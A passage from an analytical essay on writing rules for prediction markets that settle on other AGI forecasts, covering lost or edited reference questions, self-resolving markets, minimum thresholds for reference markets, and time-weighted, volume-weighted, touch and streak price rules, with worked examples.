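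Administrators can edit an open question at any time, although they try not to change its terms once people have made forecasts. They have already relaxed this question's exam requirement. If they also removed the model Ferrari requirement, the estimate might move years earlier even if nobody had changed their mind about AI. Under a literal reading of its rules, the market would then resolve YES. The market's writer could instead count only estimates made before any change to the milestone. This keeps the market about opinion, but YES holders lose some of the time they paid for, so a refund may be fairer if the edit comes early in the year.

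After a Metaculus question closes, nobody can update a forecast. If the AGI question closed in July with an estimate of November 2032, that estimate could no longer change and the item would end up resolving NO. Tamay's question deals with this by counting only changes before the close date. The parity question closes on 1 January 2035, five years before its scheduled resolution.

A second-order market can lose its source question, because Metaculus annuls questions whose criteria turn out to be unworkable and sometimes merges several questions into one page. By June 2026, the site had annulled *When will an AI program be better than humans*, on which 185 people had forecast, but the page still displayed a community estimate of August 2032. A second-order market could keep using that figure even though no forecaster would ever receive a score for it. If a merger replaced the AGI page, the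 link in the 2026 item might lead to several estimates, and the creator would have to choose one.

The AGI question was still open in June 2026, with an estimate of November 2032, so none of these problems had yet affected the 2026 item. Tamay's question already had a different problem. Half of what it measures is the Metaculus Prediction, which Metaculus deprecated in November 2024 and now shows only in a tool for comparing ways of combining forecasts.

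If the Metaculus Prediction can no longer move, its odds can't triple, and a literal reading gives NO for any later surprise. Metaculus's policy is to replace an obsolete source with a functional equivalent or annul the question. The community prediction would be a good replacement, since its Brier score on questions that resolved in 2021 was 0.108, against 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction. But this substitution would remove one of the two conditions and make YES easier. Metaculus showed the same 80% forecast from the same 526 people in December 2024 as in about September, so the change doesn't appear to have prompted any rethinking. The Manifold copy resolves however the original does, which at least avoids a separate argument.

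The person who was supposed to interpret a reference can also leave. In early 2025 the creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, leaving behind a loose definition of AGI and sister markets with deadlines up to 2048. The user dreev suggested making the markets mirror either another Manifold market, "AGI When?", which relies on a demanding Turing test, or a Metaculus question. Several traders objected that neither replacement required an AI to "learn quickly, and learn from experience", as the original definition did, while others wanted to cancel all the markets.

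During a dispute about definitions, one trader spent 4,000 mana on NO and moved the price from 10% to 5%. A second-order market with a threshold of 8% could have resolved differently because of that single purchase. dreev, who disclosed large bets on NO, was proposing rules that would affect those bets. One commenter thought that only moderators without positions should be involved. A writer choosing a reference market should therefore check that it has enough traders and that someone besides its creator can resolve it.

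Manifold's *What will be true about the first AGI that becomes accessible* has the clearest protection against losing a reference market. It waits for "AGI When?" to resolve before settling claims such as whether a US company built the first AGI. If Manifold "deletes, cancels, or closes" the reference early, the market drops that requirement and relies on its other conditions, mainly that a publicly available AI has passed the Turing test. If nothing qualifies by 22 March 2050, a moderator cancels the market. The clause works because the market has an independent test to fall back on. A market on the forecast itself has no such test, so if the forecast disappears, the market's writer has to choose between resolving to the last valid figure and refunding traders.

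By contrast, the Manifold market on monthly AGI polls resolves YES in the contradictory case where voters declare superintelligence before they declare AGI, but it has no rule for the more likely case where someone stops posting the polls.

### Circularity

Traders in a second-order market make money by predicting what other people will say, which can discourage them from using their best information. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes a game that pays two players when they give a picture the same label. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx should write "lynx" rather than "Iberian lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

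Suppose an engineer learns in November that a lab has built a system that can pass all four Metaculus tests, and that the lab will announce it in February. The engineer would buy YES in a first-order market on AGI. But the information would be almost useless in a market on Metaculus's 31 December forecast, because the forecasters won't have heard it by then. The engineer would do better to guess how they will react to December's headlines.

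A second-order market's price can also influence the forecast it tracks. Forecasting sites already borrow from each other. For example, the description of "AGI When?", as reproduced on Manifold, cites a Metaculus forecast of an 88% chance that an AI will pass a similar test before 2030. If Metaculus forecasters also look at Manifold, an error copied from one site to the other can look like independent confirmation.

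A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a second-order contract pays one cent for each percentage point in the reference forecast on a certain day. The reference forecasters give weight w to that contract's price and 1 − w to their own evidence. If the second-order traders consistently overestimate the reference by n points, the two numbers push each other up until the reference is too high by

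w × n / (1 − w)

With an error of 2 points, the reference ends up 2 points too high at a weight of 0.5 and 18 points too high at a weight of 0.9. At a weight of 1, evidence has no effect and the model has no stable answer. The real weight is probably small for Tamay's question, since only 14 people had traded in Manifold's copy. It could be much larger for a popular contract that newspapers quote.

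### A market that settles on its own last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that pays out without anyone checking what happened. They had in mind questions that are very hard to settle, such as what effect a policy had, or that will take too long. The market works in four steps:

1. People arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, combines them with some private information, and gives a probability. Nobody forecasts twice.
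2. After each forecast, the market ends with a small probability α.
3. When it ends, the last forecast stands in for the truth. Earlier participants receive money for moving the market toward it and lose money for moving the market away.
4. The last k participants receive a flat fee instead.

If the previous forecast was q₀, the participant's forecast is q and the last forecast is r, the payment is

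r × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

Suppose the market is at 40% and Mia raises it to 60%. If the last forecast is 70%, the formula gives 0.16, or about $16 if the market pays $100 per unit. If the last forecast is 45%, it gives −0.04, and she loses about $4. Before fees and scaling, she does best by reporting her expectation of the last forecast.

This tempts participants to exaggerate. The formula pays more for agreement on a confident forecast than on a cautious one. Starting from 50%, agreement at 95% pays about 25 times as much as agreement at 60%. If the last participant will see Mia's forecast and believe it, she might report 80% when she believes 60%, hoping to raise the last forecast. Hiding her forecast from that person doesn't solve the problem, because she would then shift her report toward what someone without her information would believe.

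Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by comparing each person with someone who knows much more. At least k other people forecast after Mia, each with their own information, so her influence on the last forecast is small. They prove that a false report can open a gap between her real belief and the last forecast she expects of at most

¼ × ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) × (1 − δ)^k

Here η is the smallest probability of any clue that a participant might receive, and δ measures how informative the clues are. If each person gets one yes-or-no clue that is right 80% of the time, η and δ are both 0.2, and 21 later participants are enough to bring the gap below one percentage point. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, 149 are needed.

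According to a second formula in the paper, honesty becomes the best strategy well before that, and six later participants are enough in either example. With only two possible clues, Mia can lie only by pretending she saw the opposite one, and that lie is too large to be profitable. More finely graded clues would allow smaller exaggerations, so more participants would be needed.

Because the ending is random, nobody knows whether they will be among the last k. To score about T people on average, the organizer sets α to 1 / (T + k). With T = 94 and k = 6, α is 1%, and anyone who joins has about a 6% chance of getting the flat fee.

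#### What the proof assumes

The proof that honesty is best requires five assumptions:

- Everyone is rational and indifferent to risk, and knows that everyone else is too.
- They all start from the same beliefs about how likely the outcome and the various clues are.
- Different clues lead to different forecasts, so later participants can work out what an earlier one saw.
- Once the true answer is fixed, one person's clue tells you nothing about another's.
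- Every clue is at least slightly informative, and none is close to conclusive.

Only the last of these goes beyond the usual theory of prediction markets. But the fourth assumption matters more here than in an ordinary market, because no outcome ever corrects a shared mistake. Traders in AI markets tend to read the same announcements and benchmark results. If a hundred of them react to one misleading headline, the last forecast contains one piece of bad information rather than a hundred independent pieces of evidence. Traders who disagree about what "AGI" means also don't share starting beliefs, because they are forecasting different events.

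#### The missing anchor

An equivalent design uses ordinary contracts. If the last forecast is 70%, each YES contract pays 70 cents and each NO contract pays 30 cents. One objection is that nothing ties the price to real events. If all traders expect a final price of 70 cents because they think everyone else does, the price will end at 70 cents.

Srinivasan and colleagues have a partial answer. If all the participants repeat the same number, nobody improves on the forecast before theirs, so they all earn nothing under the formula. They would earn more on average if they all told the truth. However, the proof shows only that telling the truth is a participant's best strategy when the others do the same. Srinivasan and colleagues accept that other stable patterns exist, including one in which everybody swaps the meanings of YES and NO, though they consider these less plausible. They also call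 for experiments, because nobody had yet tested the design.

Evidence from related designs is limited. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways of rewarding honest answers that no one can check, and found too little evidence to recommend using them yet. Many are so complicated that participants can't see how their answers affect their pay. One of the better results comes from a 2021 trial by Karger and colleagues, in which 1,284 people recruited online completed ten forecasting tasks. Those rewarded for predicting the forecasts of a separate group of "superforecasters", people with excellent track records, were significantly more accurate than those with no reward for accuracy.

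That result is encouraging for second-order markets. The superforecasters were scored on real outcomes, so participants who tried to match them were aiming at a well-informed estimate of the truth. The result provides little evidence about unanchored markets, which settle on their own last price, because their participants have no such group to match.

Lehmann advises scoring people against the truth whenever there is a chance of learning it, even a small one. If there is a 10% chance that someone will check the outcome, the organizer can pay for accuracy in that case and pay nothing otherwise, and people who are indifferent to risk will still do best by reporting honestly. For an AI milestone that may go untested, a contract that refunds everyone unless someone runs the test preserves more of the incentive for honesty than one that settles at its own price when no one does.

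#### Which second-order markets have an anchor

All the real markets in this section avoid settling on their own price, but their links to the world differ in strength.

| Market | What decides it | Link to the world |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of parity triple | Metaculus forecasts | Forecasters' scores depend on the real outcome, due by 2040 |
| Metaculus predicts AGI before 2030 | Metaculus median date | Forecasters' scores depend on when the tests are passed |
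| Next expert survey | Median answer | Respondents' expertise, with no score for accuracy |
| Monthly AGI polls | Votes by Manifold users | Voters' honesty, and voters may hold contracts |
| Metaculus's AGI question is too weak | The creator's judgement | A real AI system that the creator can examine |

The objection applies least to the last market, because its creator will judge an actual machine rather than a forecast. The two markets on Metaculus forecasts avoid it indirectly. Their traders only have to predict what Metaculus forecasters will say, but those forecasters have a reason to predict what will actually happen.

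That reason weakens as the resolution date gets further away. Someone who forecasts carelessly on the parity question may not get a bad score until 2040, and will never get one if Metaculus annuls the question first. A market writer who wants a more reliable reference should choose one that resolves within a year or two, such as a contract on a benchmark score, even if a question about AGI would attract more interest.

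## Setting the thresholds a reference market must meet

Suppose a contract pays out if "a prediction market believes" that AGI will arrive before 2031. Anyone can open a market on Manifold, so a trader holding YES could open one on that question, buy it up to 90% with a little play money, and cite the price as proof. To prevent this, the rules need eligibility thresholds, minimums that a market must meet before its price counts.

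Real AI markets seldom seem to set thresholds for a reference market. Most just name one reference, as the market on Metaculus's AGI date does. Manifold's *Sudden jump in AI long-horizon capabilities (1-4 hr version)* asked whether AI would take less than a year to get from tasks of up to an hour to tasks of up to four hours. The creator would treat a Metaculus resolution as "obviously sufficient", but set no minimum number of forecasters. Naming the reference gives some protection, because the writer can inspect it first. But trading can decline afterward, and a rule that admits unnamed markets without setting thresholds has no protection.

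### Kalshi's AGI contracts as a thin market

Kalshi's contracts on any company announcing AGI look like an obvious reference, since they use real money and have careful wording. They are also thin, meaning that few people trade them. Third-party trackers in April 2026 showed open interest of roughly $900 to $4,100, and days without a single trade. On 28 March 2026, PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026) listed these prices:

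| Announcement before | Price |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2028 | 51% |
| 1 July 2028 | 48% |
| 1 January 2029 | 56% |
| 1 January 2030 | 57% |
| 1 January 2031 | 62% |

An announcement before April 2028 is also an announcement before July 2028, so the July probability can't be lower than the April one. But a second-order market with a 50% threshold would have resolved YES on the April contract and NO on the July one. In June, a tracker showed the same fault in the later contracts, with a higher probability for "before 2030" than for "before 2031".

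Old trades can produce this. Someone might pay 51 cents for the April contract after an exciting headline, and nobody might trade it again for a week. If another trader then sells the July contract at 48 cents, both prices are real, but they come from different days. (A tracker that refreshes its prices at different times could also create the fault by itself.)

Wide spreads can also make an earlier deadline appear more likely to be met than a later one. Suppose the April contract has a bid of 42 cents and an ask of 60, and the July contract has a bid of 40 and an ask of 56. The midpoints are 51 and 48, but nobody can trade at either. Buying YES on July costs 56 cents and buying NO on April costs 58, so the pair costs $1.14 and might pay only $1.

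If traders really could deal at 51 and 48, the same pair would cost 48 + 49 = 97 cents and always pay at least a dollar. Buying it would be arbitrage, which means profiting from inconsistent prices whatever the outcome. But 1,000 pairs would earn only $30 before fees, after about two years, so few people would bother.

Prices in busier markets are also sometimes inconsistent with each other. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues estimated in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* that traders made about $40 million in arbitrage profits on Polymarket in the year to April 2025. Those trades, at least, pushed the prices back into line. A rule can check for inconsistency by refusing any reference contract priced above an otherwise identical one with a later deadline.

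### How many forecasters are enough?

A minimum number of traders excludes markets whose prices reflect the opinions of one or two people, or of nobody. On Manifold's *What will be true about the first AGI*, several answers, including one on whether the first AGI would have an "infinite context window", stood at exactly 50%, which is probably the starting price.

The most useful evidence on where to set the minimum comes from Rethink Priorities' *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, an analysis by Charles Dillon of 626 yes-or-no questions that resolved within a year. Dillon scored the community prediction a quarter of the way through each question's life. With each doubling of the number of forecasters, the Brier score was 0.012 lower (lower is better). Going from 8 to 128 forecasters would improve the score by 0.048, about the difference between well-calibrated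 forecasts of 73% and 82%. The 95% confidence interval ran from an improvement of 0.026 per doubling to a worsening of 0.002, so the data are also consistent with no effect.

Popular questions might also be easier ones. To get around this, Dillon followed the same questions as they gained forecasters. These are the averages for 163 of them:

| Forecasters so far | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.236 |
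| 4 | 0.232 |
| 8 | 0.197 |
| 16 | 0.193 |
| 32 | 0.179 |

About two thirds of the improvement had come by the eighth forecaster. This probably overstates the benefit of a crowd, because later forecasters had newer information. Dillon concluded that a forecast from 10 people deserves nearly as much confidence as one from 30.

A second-order market needs a reference forecast that is stable as well as accurate, because a few percentage points can decide its outcome. The community prediction moved by an average of 11.6 points as a question went from two forecasters to four, and by 7.4 points as it went from 16 to 32. A forecast of 55% could easily pass 60% because more people had joined, without any news about AI. This is a reason to require at least 30 forecasters, even if 10 would be enough for accuracy.

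A minimum as high as 90 forecasters would have excluded more than half of the yes-or-no questions that Metaculus posted in 2019 and 2020, and more than half of those with a date or number for an answer. The median was 75 forecasters for the first kind and 38 for the second.

The number of forecasters also explains little of the difference between good and bad forecasts. In the data behind *Exploring Metaculus’ community predictions*, which covers questions posted up to March 2023, its correlation with the Brier score was only about −0.08, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The subject probably matters more. Metaculus reported a Brier score of 0.207 on its yes-or-no AI questions, where always answering 50% would score 0.25. A well-calibrated forecaster who always said 71% would do about as well as Metaculus. Dillon left out questions lasting more than a year because Metaculus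 had a poor record on them, and most AGI questions last much longer.

The minimum number of traders should also depend on how the site sets its price. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared an automated market maker with an order book, using over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. The automated market maker was more accurate, particularly when a question had few traders. Fifteen traders may therefore be enough on Manifold, which uses an automated market maker, but too few on Kalshi, which uses an order book.

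Anyone who can open several accounts can inflate the number of traders by making a $1 trade from each. Counting only traders who hold a position of at least, say, $20 makes this more expensive, but the site has to publish the figures needed to check the count.

### Volume and open interest

A minimum trading volume excludes markets that nobody has traded, and it is easy to check because nearly every site displays volume. But volume is also easy to inflate. One person with two accounts can sell 1,000 contracts back and forth at 50 cents, adding $500 of volume each time. A hundred such trades add $50,000, and the only cost is the fees. Total volume also never falls, even after trading stops, so the minimum should apply to a recent period such as the last 30 days.

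A market can have high volume with few traders. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that traders who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume in Kalshi's 2024 election markets. That concentration isn't necessarily a flaw, since the study found no obvious bias in the prices toward the traders' own demographics. But a writer who wants a broad range of opinion needs to set a minimum number of traders as well as a minimum volume.

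*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* suggests that a reference market needs only a modest trading volume. Its author compared each market's accuracy with that of a forecaster who knew only the base rate, meaning how often markets in the same group resolved YES. At low volumes, the market price was barely more accurate than the base rate. Most of the improvement came with the first 1,000 mana of trading, and accuracy stopped rising at around 10,000. These results are provisional, because a commenter pointed out that the author had filtered the markets by facts nobody could know at the time of the forecast, such as the final number of traders. The author agreed and withdrew the post to rework it.

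A very high minimum would leave mostly election and sports markets. It could also favor markets with a few huge trades, which don't always have better prices. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that in Kalshi's political markets, prices in large trades were compressed toward 50% even more than prices in other trades.

Open interest is harder to fake because the money has to stay in the market. Creating $25,000 of it means locking up $25,000. However, someone who holds YES in one account and NO in another takes no risk and gets the money back when the market resolves. A minimum excludes markets in which little money is still at stake. But people can hold contracts for months without looking at them, so open interest is weak evidence that the price is current. Long-dated contracts are the least likely to meet a high minimum, because few traders want to tie up money until 2031.

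### Orders near the price and the spread

The value of open orders near the current price shows how hard that price is to move. A rule might require at least $2,000 of orders within five cents of the midpoint, which excludes markets that a small purchase could move. A trader can fake this by placing large orders before the check and cancelling them afterward. Checking at several random times makes that riskier, because someone might accept the orders.

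Waiting orders don't always reflect an opinion about AI. Under Kalshi's *Initial Market Maker Program Terms and Conditions*, participants must post quotes in designated contracts during specified hours. These quotes are still real offers and make the price harder to push. But quotes from two firms meeting an obligation are weaker evidence of what traders believe than orders from fifty people who each chose to trade.

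A maximum spread excludes prices that give only a rough estimate of the probability. If the highest bid is 50 cents and the lowest ask is 70, the midpoint is 60%, but traders could believe the probability is anywhere between 50% and 70%. Ten cents is a natural limit for Polymarket, which switches from the midpoint to the last trade when the spread is wider than that. The rule should also ignore orders below a minimum size, because a bid for one contract at 59 cents and an offer of one at 61 would make the spread look narrow.

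Both requirements can backfire if they are too strict. Traders often withdraw their orders when news breaks because they don't want to trade at an outdated price. A market subject to a two-cent limit on the bid-ask spread could therefore become ineligible just when opinion about AGI changes. Manifold's automated market maker and Metaculus have no bid and ask to measure, so a rule that covers those sites needs a different test.

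### Age, independence and the milestone

A minimum age stops people from opening a market just to satisfy the rule, and it gives traders time to research the question. In the Manifold study, prices in 4,215 AI markets had about 17% less error than the base-rate forecaster three days after opening, 31% less at the halfway point and 64% less three days before resolution. Much of the late improvement comes from the event being close, so it isn't evidence that old markets on distant events are accurate. A patient manipulator can open a market early and leave it idle, so it is better to count age from the day the market first met the other minimums. A 90-day minimum is reasonable for AGI, but would exclude every market on a model that a lab announced last month.

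Whoever writes the second-order market should not run the reference market, because they could then edit its criteria or resolve it in their own favor. Overlap among traders is harder to deal with, because AI forecasting is a small field and the same people often trade in both markets. Banning all overlap would also let any trader disqualify a reference market by buying one contract in it. A cap is safer, such as barring any holder of the second-order contract from owning more than 5% of the reference market's open interest. Traders can evade a cap by using a second account or trading through a friend, and where positions are private, only the exchange can check.

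None of these minimums helps if the reference market is about something else. A rule that accepted any market on "AGI before 2030" would let traders choose between Kalshi's contract on OpenAI and its higher-priced one on any company. Someone could also create a new market with the same title and much easier criteria. But requiring identical wording would usually leave one market, or none. A workable compromise is to list the features that must match: the event, who may trigger it, the deadline, and any limits on which AI systems qualify.

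### Three markets under two sets of thresholds

Suppose a second-order contract pays if prediction markets give at least a 60% chance that a company will announce AGI before 2031. Three hypothetical markets, all with order books, are candidates for the reference market.

| | Kestrel | Heron | Plover | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 66% | 57% | 63% | – | – |
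| Traders | 14 | 420 | 2,600 | 10 | 200 |
| Volume, last 30 days | $2,000 | $90,000 | $900,000 | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Open interest | $1,500 | $60,000 | $350,000 | $1,000 | $25,000 |
| Orders within 5 cents | $150 | $4,000 | $30,000 | $100 | $2,000 |
| Spread | 12¢ | 3¢ | 1¢ | 15¢ or less | 5¢ or less |
| Age | 20 days | 200 days | 300 days | 14 days | 90 days |
| Independent of author and holders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Required | Required |
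| What counts | AGI announced | AGI announced | "Near-AGI" is enough | Any AGI claim | AGI announced |

All three markets pass the lenient thresholds, but only Heron passes the strict ones. Kestrel fails on every measure of activity. Plover is by far the busiest market and fails only because its wording lets weaker claims count, which may be why its price is higher than Heron's.

Kalshi's AGI contracts, with open interest of $900 to $4,100, would all fail the strict minimum, and the smallest would fail even the lenient one. A writer who used them would have to accept a thin reference market.

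### Naming one market, or combining several

The result for the invented contract depends on how the rule combines the eligible markets.

| Rule | Lenient thresholds | Strict thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Heron, named in advance | NO | NO |
| Any eligible market at 60% or more | YES | NO |
| All eligible markets at 60% or more | NO | NO |
| Median of eligible markets at 60% or more | YES (63%) | NO (57%) |

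The strict thresholds leave one market, so the method of combining no longer matters. With the lenient ones it decides the outcome.

A simple calculation shows how the methods differ. Suppose that opinion is really below 60%, but each market has a chance q of showing 60% or more anyway, because of a stray trade or an old quote. If these errors are independent, the chance of a false YES from three markets is

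- any one: 1 − (1 − q)³
- all three: q³
- median: 3q² − 2q³

If q, the chance that a single market wrongly shows opinion above 60%, is 10%, the chance of a false result is 27% when any one of three markets is enough, 0.1% when all three must agree, and 2.8% when the median is used. Requiring all three gives the fewest false results, but it is also more likely to miss a real rise above 60%. If each market has a 90% chance of showing such a rise, all three will show it only 73% of the time, while the median will show it 97% of the time. The median's advantage over a single market shrinks if traders copy prices from one site to another, because the markets' errors are then no longer independent.

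"Any one" is the worst choice for a rule that accepts markets it doesn't name. Each new market adds another chance of a false YES, and a manipulator needs to move only the one that costs the least to move. "All" has the opposite weakness, because someone holding NO can block a YES by keeping just one price down. Also, if no market is eligible, it is technically true that all eligible markets are above 60%, so the condition is met.

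Naming one market in advance is the simplest method, and traders can read that market's criteria before they buy. It works well when one active market closely matches the milestone, but it depends on that market staying open and active.

When several good matches exist, the best rule is probably to name three in advance and take their median price. The writer can apply strict thresholds when choosing the markets and looser ones when reading the prices, so that a quiet week doesn't disqualify a sound market. The rule also has to cover the case where only two remain eligible. The median of two prices is their average, so Kestrel and Plover would give 64.5% without Heron, and Kestrel and Heron would give 61.5% without Plover. Both results are above 60%, even though Heron, the only market that passed every strict test, is at 57%. Refunding traders when fewer than three markets qualify would avoid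 settling the contract on the prices of whichever markets remained.

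## Measuring a sustained price

A contract that names a reference market also needs a rule for turning weeks of changing prices into a single YES or NO. Suppose the contract asks whether the reference market "held 50%" for two weeks. At least seven rules could decide that, and they can give different results for the same two weeks.

### Seven rules and their formulas

Let p(t) be the price at time t, b the level it has to reach, and T the length of the window, the period the rule covers. For the two averages, split the window into stretches of constant price. Stretch i has price pᵢ and lasts dᵢ hours, during which traders exchange vᵢ contracts. The symbol Σ means a sum over all the stretches.

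| Rule | Condition for YES |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | p(t₀) ≥ b at one stated moment t₀ |
| Touch | p(t) ≥ b at any moment in the window |
| Streak | p(t) ≥ b at every moment of an unbroken period of length L |
| Share of time | (time with p(t) ≥ b) / T ≥ f, where f is a stated share |
| Time-weighted average price (TWAP) | Σ pᵢdᵢ / Σ dᵢ ≥ b |
| Volume-weighted average price (VWAP) | Σ pᵢvᵢ / Σ vᵢ ≥ b |
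| Median of regular samples | The middle value of n evenly spaced readings ≥ b |

The two averages differ only in their weights. A TWAP gives an hour at 60% the same weight whether traders exchanged ten contracts or ten thousand, while a VWAP gives the busier hour a thousand times as much weight. A VWAP is also undefined for a window without trades, so it can't be used for markets as quiet as Kalshi's AGI contracts.

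Software often computes a TWAP from a running total. Park, Bastani and Kim (2022), in *ACon²*, a paper on price feeds for blockchains, give the formula

TWAP = (C₁ − C₀) / (t₁ − t₀)

where C is the cumulative price, which grows by price times time. Two hours at 60% add 120 to it. Anyone who has the total at the start and at the end of the window can work out the average without storing the prices in between.

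### One price history, seven verdicts

An invented reference market runs from 1 to 14 February, with times in UTC. Its price is 44% for the first five days and 52% after that, except for a brief spike in the first period and a brief dip in the second.

| Period | Price | Hours | Contracts traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 February, apart from the spike | 44% | 118 | 2,000 |
| Spike on 3 February, 16:00 to 18:00 | 80% | 2 | 1,500 |
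| 6–14 February, apart from the dip | 52% | 215 | 4,000 |
| Dip on 10 February, 03:00 to 04:00 | 45% | 1 | 500 |

With the level at 50%, the seven rules give these results:

| Rule | Measurement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot at noon on 14 February | 52% | YES |
| Touch | Highest price 80% | YES |
| Streak of seven days | Longest run 4 days 20 hours | NO |
| Share of time, at least half | 64.6% | YES |
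| TWAP | 49.3% | NO |
| VWAP | 54.8% | YES |
| Median of hourly readings | 52% | YES |

The TWAP is (118 × 44 + 2 × 80 + 215 × 52 + 1 × 45) / 336 = 49.3%. It falls short of 50% even though the price was above that level for most of the fortnight, because five days at 6 points below it outweigh nine days at 2 points above it. Whether the median clears the level depends only on which side of it most readings fall.

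The VWAP passes only because of the two-hour spike, which took up 0.6% of the time but 19% of the trading. Without the spike, the VWAP would be 49.0%. A snapshot at noon on 4 February would have given NO, and so would a share-of-time rule that required 80% of the time instead of half.

There is still a case for giving busy hours more weight. MetaDAO, a crypto organization that makes decisions through markets, compares the price of its token if a proposal passes with the price if it fails. The proposal passes if the three-day TWAP of the first price is at least 3% above that of the second. Delphi Digital objects that most people pay attention only near the end, while a TWAP gives the quiet first day as much weight as the last. This objection is fair for a three-day vote but matters less for a market on AGI, which has no closing rush in an ordinary two-week period. A VWAP has a worse fault,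 because one afternoon of heavy trading can decide the result.

The right measure depends on what "held 50%" is supposed to mean. It is the median or the share of time if the phrase means that traders mostly thought the milestone more likely than not, and the TWAP if it means that the average level of belief was at least 50%.

### Why touch rules so often give YES

The touch rule is the loosest of the seven. Every other rule in the table can give YES only if the price was at or above the level at some moment, which is enough to satisfy the touch rule. A touch rule is also much easier to satisfy than most people would guess, even when nobody manipulates the price and every trader is sensible.

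Suppose prices are fair, meaning that no plan for buying and selling has an expected profit or loss. Someone buys a contract now at price p. They will sell as soon as the price reaches a higher level b, or at the end of the window if it never does. Because prices are fair, the sale brings in p on average. Let P be the chance that the price reaches b. In those cases the sale brings in at least b, and in all the others it brings in at least zero, so

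p ≥ P × b

and therefore

P ≤ p / b

For a market at 30%, the chance that the price touches 50% is at most 0.30 / 0.50 = 60%. The price can therefore be more likely than not to touch 50%, even though the milestone is priced at only 30%. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) proves the general form of this inequality, including for prices that jump suddenly.

The chance that a fair price of p will rise to b equals p/b under two conditions. The price must not jump past b when it first gets there, and every contract that never reaches b must end up worthless, so the window must last until the reference market resolves. When both hold, 60% of markets at 30% will touch 50%, and in half of those the milestone will never happen, as a fair price of 50% implies.

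Jumps lower the figure. If the only possible news is a surprise announcement, the price might sit at 30% and then go straight to 100% or to zero. It then touches 50% just 30% of the time. A window that closes early also lowers it. If the prices that don't reach b stand at m on average when the window closes, and there are no jumps, then

P = (p − m) / (b − m)

With m at 20%, the market at 30% touches 50% a third of the time.

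A rule that checks the price only on the last day is stricter than one that counts any touch of the level. If a price moves in small steps, equally likely to go up or down, it is about twice as likely to touch the level as to finish at or above it, because about half of the prices that touch the level finish below it.

#### Does the limit hold in real markets?

The derivation assumes fair prices, but real prices may not be fair. In *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*, Aldous (2013) calls fairness a hypothesis and checks it against prices from the betting site Intrade for the 2012 Republican presidential nomination. Suppose a trader buys a contract on each candidate when that candidate's price first reaches b cents. Exactly one contract will pay 100 cents, so if prices are fair, the number of candidates who ever reach b should be 100/b on average.

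| Level | Expected candidates | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 16.6 | 6 | 9 |
| 12.5 | 8 | 10 |

The fit is good for a race that commentators at the time thought unusually volatile, but one race is a small test. Aldous also points out that low prices in long-running contracts tend to be too high, because sellers have to tie up money for a small gain. Thinly traded markets are probably less fair in this sense than busy ones. In a thin AI market, a stray order can move the price to 50% without any change in what people believe, so the price could touch that level more often than p/b allows.

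One AI market on Manifold's 2026 list has a touch rule, because it only requires Metaculus to predict AGI before 2030 "at some point in 2026". In late October 2025, the Metaculus community prediction implied roughly a 32% chance of general AI before 2030. If the forecast moves as a fair price would, its chance of ever reaching 50% was at most 64%, and somewhat less within a single year.

#### Rules with a floating window

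The p/b limit applies to one starting price and one fixed level. Tamay's question about AI surprises, which Manifold copied, is whether the odds will triple "within any two-month period" before it closes. Each day starts a new two-month window with its own starting price and level, which gives the odds another chance to triple.

The chances add up quickly. Ten years contain 60 separate two-month periods. If the odds have only a 2% chance of tripling in each, and the periods are independent, the chance that they triple in at least one is

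1 − 0.98⁶⁰ = 70%

The real figure would be higher, because the windows overlap. A rise from mid-January to mid-March counts even if the odds don't triple in January and February or in March and April. A writer who wants to record a single surprise should fix the starting date, or at least raise the threshold as the number of windows grows.

The same applies to averages. A rule that uses "the seven-day TWAP on 1 March" checks the average once, but a rule that accepts "any seven-day TWAP before 2028" is a touch rule on a smoothed price.

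### How a momentary dip breaks a streak

In the invented history, the price stood at 52% for the last nine days except for a one-hour dip. Under a strict streak rule, that dip restarts the count and leaves runs of 4 days 3 hours and 4 days 20 hours, so the price fails a seven-day requirement. If the rule uses trade prices, a single sale at 49.9 cents is enough to restart the count.

Fair prices cross back and forth a good deal. Aldous counts the crossings with another betting plan, which also works for a single market. Buy a contract whenever the price reaches b, sell if it falls to a lower level a, and repeat until the market resolves. Each round trip loses b − a. If the milestone happens, the last contract gains 1 − b. The expected total is zero, so if the price doesn't jump, the average number of falls from b to a is

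p × (1 − b) / (b − a)

For a market that starts at 30%, the average number of falls from 50% to 40% is 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 1.5. Only 60% of such markets ever reach 50%, so those that do fall back to 40% an average of two and a half times. (In the Republican race, the formula predicted 8 falls from 20 to 10 across all the candidates, and there were 7.)

Noise can also break a streak. Suppose opinion is firmly above 50%, but each hour has an independent 1% chance that a stray order leaves the price below that level. The chance of an unbroken week is then 0.99¹⁶⁸, or 18%, and the chance of two unbroken weeks is about 3%. A rule that requires a long streak with no exceptions therefore mostly tests whether stray orders moved the price.

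Writers can make a streak rule less fragile by allowing a small total time below the level, such as two hours a week, or by applying the streak to daily averages. With daily averages, the invented market passes with nine qualifying days in a row, because it averaged 51.7% on 10 February despite the dip. The spike on 3 February doesn't help YES holders under this version, because that day's average was only 47%.

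### The AI bubble market

The dispute on Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop by X date?* was about how fast and how lasting a price move has to be. The market uses the price of a fund that holds seven large technology companies, the Roundhill Magnificent Seven ETF. If pₜ is the closing price on trading day t, the market resolves YES when

(pₜ − pₜ₊ₛ) / pₜ ≥ 0.35

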